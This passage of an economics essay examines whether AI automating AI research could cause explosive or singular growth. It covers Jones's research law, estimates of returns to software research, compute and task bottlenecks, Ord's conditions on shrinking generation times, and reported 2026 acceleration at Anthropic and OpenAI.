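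This overstates the loss to the economy as a whole. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, so customers mostly moved to something better. The market also grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, and the revenue of models still on sale after a year had hardly changed. Developers also carry part of their investment into the next version as methods and data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this inherited capability loses value at a fifth to a sixth of the rate of the versions themselves. Their figures describe customers who switch easily, and companies with complicated software probably replace models more slowly.

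### Does the result rest on a knife edge?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that forecasts of explosive growth depend on the exact value of one exponent, α in the equation Y = aK^α, where Y is output and K is capital, including AI workers. If α is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If α is slightly below 1, growth eventually stops, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Hammond considers diminishing returns close to a bedrock principle of economics and sees little reason to assume that α is exactly 1.

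In a variant of Hanson's model where technology improves with production experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model has no steady growth path.

The size of the exponent's effect depends on the period. The next table uses the last case from the depreciation table, in which saving is 25%, depreciation is 30% and initial output per unit of capital is 2.

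| Exponent on capital | Output after 20 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.3 times the start | levels off at 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times | levels off at 7.7 times |
| 0.95 | 21 times | levels off at about 16,000 times |
| 1 | 55 times | grows by 20% a year forever |
| 1.05 | 264 times | infinite in year 61 |

Hammond is right that a tiny change in the exponent around 1 determines whether growth lasts forever. But an economy with an exponent of 0.95, roughly what a 5% share for natural resources implies, would still grow enormously before it levelled off. An exponent of 0.8 would be a more serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth.

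Erdil and Besiroglu, whose forecasts Hammond criticises, have a reason for expecting an exponent near 1. In the ordinary production function, the exponents on capital and labour already add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output. Growth from investment runs into diminishing returns only because nobody can invest in more workers. Once firms can build AI workers, they can increase both inputs together, and the usual brake disappears. (If AI also does research, Erdil and Besiroglu argue, an exponent of 0.68 is enough for accelerating growth.)

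They also calculate what explosive growth would require without technological progress. The result depends on the cost of a machine that does one worker's job, which they estimate at $15,000 based on the computing power of the human brain. At that cost, growth exceeds 30% a year if people save 20% of output. This calculation ignores depreciation. At 30% depreciation, the necessary saving rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

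The cost estimate is the weak point in this argument. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, the machine would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 industrial robot, the saving rate would have to be about 83%. Cheaper hardware would lower these figures, but then the growth would no longer come from capital accumulation alone.

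Hammond doubts that copying works for a whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers. Hammond also argues that guest workers in Qatar are poorly paid because an almost unlimited supply of labour makes each additional worker worth little. The Qatar example does not closely match the model, in which investors add machines and buildings along with workers. The pizza example raises a harder problem, because people have to want the extra output.

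Imas examines what happens when income shifts from workers to owners, who spend less of it. In one example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and workers spend 90% of any additional income while owners spend only 20%. Output drops by almost half, even though the economy could produce much more. This example assumes that savings do not become investment. When Imas adds investment, more than half of output would have to be invested to prevent a slump. In the growth formula, by contrast, the same rise in saving would speed up growth because people would put the money into new machines. The two models differ on whether investors would still build machines when consumers already had most of what they wanted.

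Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want and governments could give everyone a stake in the capital. Weak demand could still slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that raising each person's consumption is harder than feeding and housing more people, but they see a lot of room to raise it even with today's technology, because in most countries output would have to rise by orders of magnitude before the average resident lived like the richest. Growth beyond that would require goods that nobody has invented yet.

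## AI that improves its successors with people and hardware held fixed

If the numbers of people and chips stay constant, only better software can enlarge the AI workforce. AI systems would then have to improve their own software fast enough to make up for each improvement being harder to find than the last.

### The feedback between software and research

AI labour is compute times software efficiency, L = CA. Putting this into Jones's law, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), gives

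dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute constant, the growth rate can change only through the last term. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the AI workforce, which speeds up research by about λ%. The same gain makes the next 1% about β% harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. More chips would raise the growth rate but would not change whether progress accelerates, stays steady, or slows down.

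A constant number of human researchers cannot produce this result while ideas get harder to find, because their discoveries do not create more researchers. Better software creates more researchers, much as better farming feeds more inventors in Kremer's model.

Ord takes the substitution from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, and notes that Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999 and 2003) used it much earlier. In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips. Ord regards the software version as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, not just cheaper to run. But it is a lower bound only if AI can already do all the research, as the equation assumes.

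The next table shows how long efficiency takes to double ten times (roughly a thousandfold gain) if the first doubling takes eight months.

| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | takes 13% less time | 46 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | takes the same time | 80 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | takes 11% more time | 133 months |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after 62 months. In the bottom row, it keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up, but not by how much. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, the ratio is still 1.5, but ten doublings take only 37 months.

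### Estimates of the returns to software research

Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. Jones's formula for long-run growth, g = λn/β, rearranges to λ/β = g/n, the past growth rate of technology divided by the past growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

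The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply returns to research of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and about 5 for chip density. If the returns to AI research were as low as 0.3, the feedback would fade quickly.

Software seems to lie between the two. In a 2025 Forethought report on whether automation would cause a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research inputs grew. Tadepalli gives their range for the returns as 1 to 4 and also lists other estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

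Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Davidson and Houlden (2025) are more cautious in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

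These forecasts extend Jones's law far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Phil Trammell, in an interview with Epoch AI, objects that the law sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. A thousand engineers may improve an assembly line faster than ten can, but even an infinite number could make only limited progress in five minutes. Trammell adds that the law could also underestimate progress, because human researchers are hard to coordinate when each understands only part of a project, and a single large AI system might not have that problem.

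### Tasks that AI cannot do

The equation also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few good ones. In the same interview, Trammell and his interviewer, Anson Ho, consider OpenAI running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Even alongside human researchers, the copies could not make progress arbitrarily fast, because GPT-3 cannot do most of the work.

Tadepalli builds this into the theory by splitting AI research into tasks. The model uses these quantities:

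- *Capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the rest.
- *Efficiency*, ν (nu), is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on a task it can do.
- AI labour, X, is efficiency times the compute that runs AI researchers. The unit is the work of one human researcher.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It lies between 0 and 1, which makes the tasks complements: extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0, the task with the least work sets the pace for all of them.

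The developer assigns people and compute to tasks in the way that produces the most research. As long as the human-only tasks are short of labour, all the people work on those. Total output, or *research capacity*, is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Once α reaches X/(L + X), the developer can spread labour evenly over all tasks, and research capacity is simply L + X.

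Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, AI labour worth 1,000 more, and σ = 0.61. Divide the research into 100 equal tasks. If AI can do 50 of them, each of those gets AI labour worth 20 researchers and each of the other 50 gets two people. Research capacity is then about 430, below the 1,100 available, because the human-only tasks limit it. Ten times as much AI labour would raise capacity only to about 550, and no amount could raise it above about 590.

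Suppose AI now learns more tasks while its labour stays at 1,000. When it can do about 91 of the 100 tasks, each of those gets AI labour equivalent to 11 researchers. The 100 people can concentrate on the other nine, which get about 11 people each. No task is short of labour any more, and capacity reaches 1,100. Learning the remaining tasks doesn't raise capacity further, because the same labour still has to cover the same 100 tasks.

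| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 171 | 176 | 177 |
| 50% | 428 | 546 | 591 |
| 80% | 992 | 3,250 | 6,200 |
| 95% | 1,100 | 9,140 | 217,000 |

A tenfold increase in AI labour adds 3% to research capacity when AI can do a fifth of the work, but multiplies capacity by eight when AI can do 95% of it.

### The two conditions for acceleration

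Tadepalli assumes that efficiency and capability both depend on the general level of AI technology, which takes over the symbol A. Efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the human-only share of tasks, 1 − α, equals A^(−μ), where η (eta) and μ (mu) measure how strongly each responds. Research capacity R takes the place of L in Jones's law. With people and compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

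- the efficiency condition, λη > β
- the capability condition, λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition is the earlier condition, λ > β, adjusted for how much efficiency rises as technology improves. The two conditions are identical if η = 1.

The capability condition arises because tasks that only humans can do limit research capacity. Even with unlimited AI labour, capacity could not exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where 1 − α is the human-only share of tasks. At σ = 0.61, this limit rises almost sixfold each time the human-only share halves. AI therefore never has to take over the last task, as long as the human-only share shrinks fast enough. Earlier economic models had emphasised full automation as the requirement for explosive growth.

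If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the extra AI labour goes to tasks that already have plenty of it. The tasks that only humans can do then determine how fast research goes. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly limit growth however fast everything else improves.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the AI workforce stays the same size and research capacity can't exceed L + X. Jones's law then applies as it does to a constant human population, so growth fades. In this model, under the strictest reading of "without population growth", a fixed workforce gets only a temporary boost from being able to do a wider range of tasks.

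That result depends on Tadepalli counting better work on an existing task as an efficiency gain. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would therefore count as a larger workforce. The result applies only if AI stops getting better at its existing tasks, and the model leaves out any explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

Research also may not divide neatly into tasks. Trammell tells Epoch AI about an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain something in an email and then discuss it in a video call. An AI system could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. If many research tasks are linked in this way, AI may have little effect until it can do several connected tasks, and the effect may then arrive suddenly.

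### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli checks both conditions against recent data by comparing the speed of progress with the growth of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

The best measure of efficiency would be the compute needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. The evidence for this measure covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the other half equally among three estimates based on training. The last column of the table divides each rate by the growth of research staff to show what the returns would be if that estimate were used alone.

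| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on hard science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on their scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

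The weighted average gain is about 2.5 times a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). At that value, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress slows down if each doubling makes AI less than twice as efficient.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this "time horizon" has doubled every 131 days. About 46% of that growth comes from better software, and the rest from larger training runs, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

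The next step is to convert a longer time horizon into a larger share of tasks. Based on the lengths of 96 tasks that people completed for METR, each doubling of the horizon appears to let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, where the required value is again 1.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from the plausible ranges.

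| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since that figure depends on which ranges one considers plausible. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

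The capability estimate may be unreliable. The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last months. Counting every task over an hour instead would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. No one has measured σ for AI research, so the value of 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy. If σ were 0 and the tasks over an hour gave the right figure, capability returns would be about 0.5, and capability would become a serious obstacle too.

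The staff figures may already be out of date as a measure of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than staff, efficiency must also improve much faster to give the same returns.

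### Are experiments the real limit?

In Tadepalli's model, compute is only used to run AI researchers, but developers also need it to train models and test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. Better software can let the same chips run more AI researchers, but the extra researchers may have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

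Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that all hardware stays fixed. In their model, whether compute bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and research labour.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for acceleration |
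|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share of research input > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When the elasticity is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments, so the original condition still applies. When it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

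One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

But the models also grew, and researchers may learn little about a large model from testing a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the estimate using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. In theory it cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable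 from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, whereas the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that it is nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong, especially the one close to zero.

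Ho and Whitfill look at the middle case, in which the elasticity is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research input. Doubling AI labour without adding compute then increases research effort by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns by about two thirds, to below 1, which is enough to prevent acceleration.

The dispute depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Such a one-time gain does not change the conditions in the table. But if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but consider the question open.

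AI companies could find out more by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Improvements that need larger models

Even without a shortage of experiments, better algorithms may not help much if the stock of chips stays constant. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. That factor is the source of the lowest efficiency estimate, 1.1 times a year.

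Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to make use of the better algorithms.

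If real progress is like this, past gains in software are a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with fixed hardware, because developers made those gains while their training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. The price of *running* models is a more direct measure for the size of the AI workforce, and it has fallen quickly. But part of that decline may also depend on growing hardware, since developers can use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run.

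AI might also speed up only some kinds of software research. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes one stage 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

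Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, since AI systems can test a change and measure the result. In fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower and costs more.

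Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself with people and compute fixed. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Under their assumptions, the feedback sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI after a 16-point rise, or about 9% faster per point, and they probably overstated the speedup. But that average covers a period that began when AI coding tools were new, and the effect of each point seems to be growing.

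## How quickly AI generations must replace one another

The feedback equation dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β) assumes that each improvement in AI immediately speeds up work on the next one. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research. This delay is called the generation time. Ord argues that, however large the improvements are, growth can become singular, meaning infinite at a finite date, only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough.

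### Improvement in steps

Ord writes the continuous kind of feedback as dA/dt = f(A), where A is the level of AI and f(A) is how fast AI at that level improves. The step-by-step version is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is the level after n AI generations and f(Aₙ) is now the whole gain from one generation to the next. In the continuous version, a gain that researchers make in the morning speeds up their work in the afternoon. In the step-by-step version, the same system does the research until its successor is ready.

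Many feedback loops work in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to travel between them. People rarely notice jumps that short, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough, but a step in AI development can last months.

The table compares the two versions for the earlier example, in which λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. In the last column, research starts at the same speed, but a new system arrives only every four months.

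| Months | Efficiency with continuous improvement | Efficiency with a new system every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 40 | 180 | 38 |
| 60 | 48 million | 820 |
| 80 | infinite since month 62 | 140,000 |

Growth in the last column is still super-exponential. The first new system is 32% more efficient than the one before it, and the twentieth is 3.7 times as efficient as the nineteenth. But only 20 generations fit into 80 months, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite then and at any later date.

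A stronger feedback would not change this. If f(A) is A², the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite date, while the step-by-step version grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation with a fixed delay. With a fixed generation time, super-exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the ordinary continuous equation, it avoids doing so only for a narrow range of feedbacks, such as a growth rate proportional to log A.

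### What singular growth requires

Generation times need not stay fixed, since better AI may also work faster. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the *boundlessness condition*.

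The proof starts with the case where the generation times add up to infinity. Only finitely many generations then fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, however many generations there are. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date, and together they take A past every finite level.

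Far exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extraordinarily fast but never singular. In another, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, and growth is singular.

The first case is still faster over any period that matters. Suppose the first generation takes a year and A starts at 1. In the first case, A has more than 600 digits after 25 months. In the second, the gains add up to only about 14 after a million generations, and the singularity is a century away. Ord accepts that categories defined by what happens at infinity may not apply neatly to a finite world.

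*Doubling time* is a different quantity, and it cannot show whether growth is singular. It combines the length of a generation with the size of the gain:

doubling time = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples A in two seconds. In the example with a new system every four months, the doubling time falls from about ten months in the first generation to about two in the twentieth and keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays the same. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth, but we need the generation time to tell whether A will become infinite in a finite time.

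### Generations that keep getting shorter

Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord uses as an illustration, has generation times that shrink fast enough. AI systems take over the research that keeps computer chips improving. When chips double in speed, the AI researchers who run on them also double in speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

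2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, less than two days remain before the singularity.

Moravec later found that slower improvement is enough, such as when the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes three and the third 1.3, and infinitely many generations fit into less than 20 months.

Growth is not on course for a singularity if the nth generation of machines is only n times as fast as the first. The generations then take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than six months, as do the fifth to eighth, and the ninth to sixteenth. Each time the number of generations doubles, at least six more months pass, so the total time has no limit. Ten generations take 35 months, 100 take 62 and 1,000 take 90, even though the thousandth lasts less than nine hours.

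Solomonoff's model leaves out many practical constraints. Each doubling of chip speed has needed more researchers and more capital than the last, and even a perfect design takes time to manufacture, so real generation times cannot keep shrinking towards zero.

Suppose the first AI generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a lower limit, infinitely many generations would take a total of 60 months, and growth would be singular. If no generation can take less than one month, the developer reaches that limit after about 17 generations and 50 months. The table assumes that each generation improves AI by 20%.

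| Months | Level of AI without a floor | Level of AI with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 | 66 | 55 |
| 59 | 1,000 | 110 |
| 60 | infinite | 140 |
| 72 | infinite | 1,200 |

The two columns are identical for more than four years and then diverge within months. After month 50, the last column shows ordinary exponential growth, though much faster than at the start. AI improves about ninefold a year, whereas it would have improved by 44% in the first year if generations had stayed at six months.

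Growth depends heavily on how low the floor is. If it were one week instead of one month, the developer would reach it after about 58 months. At 20% a week, AI would then improve 13,000-fold a year. Weekly gains of that size may well be impossible to sustain, but a floor does not by itself make growth slow.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to pass through similar phases:

- While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
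- As AI does more of the research, generation times shrink and growth becomes super-exponential.
- Once generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate.
- When little room for improvement is left, growth slows and AI levels off.

This sequence assumes that each generation brings the same percentage gain until the last phase. If each brought the same *absolute* gain instead, growth at the floor would be linear. The final level might be the best that any intelligence can do, but Ord thinks progress could stop much earlier because of the type of hardware or algorithm, or missing training data.

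### Why there is probably a floor

Training is the most obvious obstacle to replacing AI generations quickly. In a 2025 report, Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each successor faster to train, so that the time between generations keeps shrinking. Ord notes that they do not expect such improvements to continue forever, and he thinks training time would eventually stop falling.

Faster researchers would shorten only part of each AI generation. Suppose a generation takes six months, with three months of design followed by three months of training. If AI systems do the design work ten times as fast, the generation still takes 3.3 months, and even instant design would leave the three months of training. Experiments also limit the speedup, because researchers have to wait for a result before they can build on it.

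Improving hardware takes longer still. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production, and gives their time lags as a reason to doubt that progress would accelerate extremely suddenly. In the chip-production loop, robots would have to mine raw materials and build factories before they could make new chips for training a better AI system.

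Some loops are already very short, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold in seconds. Ord thinks such a loop would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Its gains would add up to a finite total, so it would fail the boundlessness condition. A developer therefore can't avoid a three-month training run just by repeating a faster loop more often.

These are stronger reasons to doubt singular growth than to doubt very fast growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress. In July 2026, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that one is still a credible possibility.

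### What A measures

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale. For example, chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the programs' odds have grown exponentially. Ord sees no agreed way to decide which scale is the natural one.

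Whether growth is singular depends much less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But an infinite score does not always mean infinite intelligence. Suppose A is the average number of hours an AI system works on a set of tasks before it makes a mistake. A system that makes one mistake every 100 hours scores 100. A system that never makes a mistake scores infinity, even though it may be unable to do anything other than those tasks.

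METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the tested kind at any length, but might still be bad at learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas. Ord suspects that progress may stall on problems whose answers a computer cannot check, so effective compute could also go to infinity without making AI good at everything.

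A few years of data also cannot show that growth is singular. Suppose a measure of AI, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reach infinity, even though its growth rate kept rising. The conditions for singular growth cover all future progress, so a developer could meet them after years of slow progress or fail to meet them after years of rapid progress.

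### What the recent acceleration measures

AI progress sped up in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

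The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

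Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data also allow a different explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, points out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later, in which case the index does not show a feedback loop.

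Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the reported doubling in the speed of AI progress and estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Part of AI progress comes from more training compute, so software progress would have to be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final guess is that doubling the speed of progress took about a tenfold speedup in research labour, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally.

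None of these figures measures how long a generation takes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend in the index at 29 points a year, which could come from two generations a year that each gained 14.5 points or from four that each gained about seven. If no generation can take less than three months, a developer with two generations a year could still double its speed by shortening them, but one with four would already be at the limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

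OpenAI's figures concern *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it for particular tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

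METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out one internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates any lasting change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into one new base model around March 2026. Such a backlog can produce a steep fall without help from AI. Some of the fall could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement problem. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small.

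Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that researchers at METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the explanation, perplexity per year is again a speed, which combines how often OpenAI trains a new base model with how much better each one is.

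The intervals between models are closer to generation time, but only if one chooses the right models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and a version of GPT-5.3 two months later. Yet Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most progress came from later stages of training. Counting releases would therefore give many short generations, far more than counting major advances in pretraining, of which there were hardly any.

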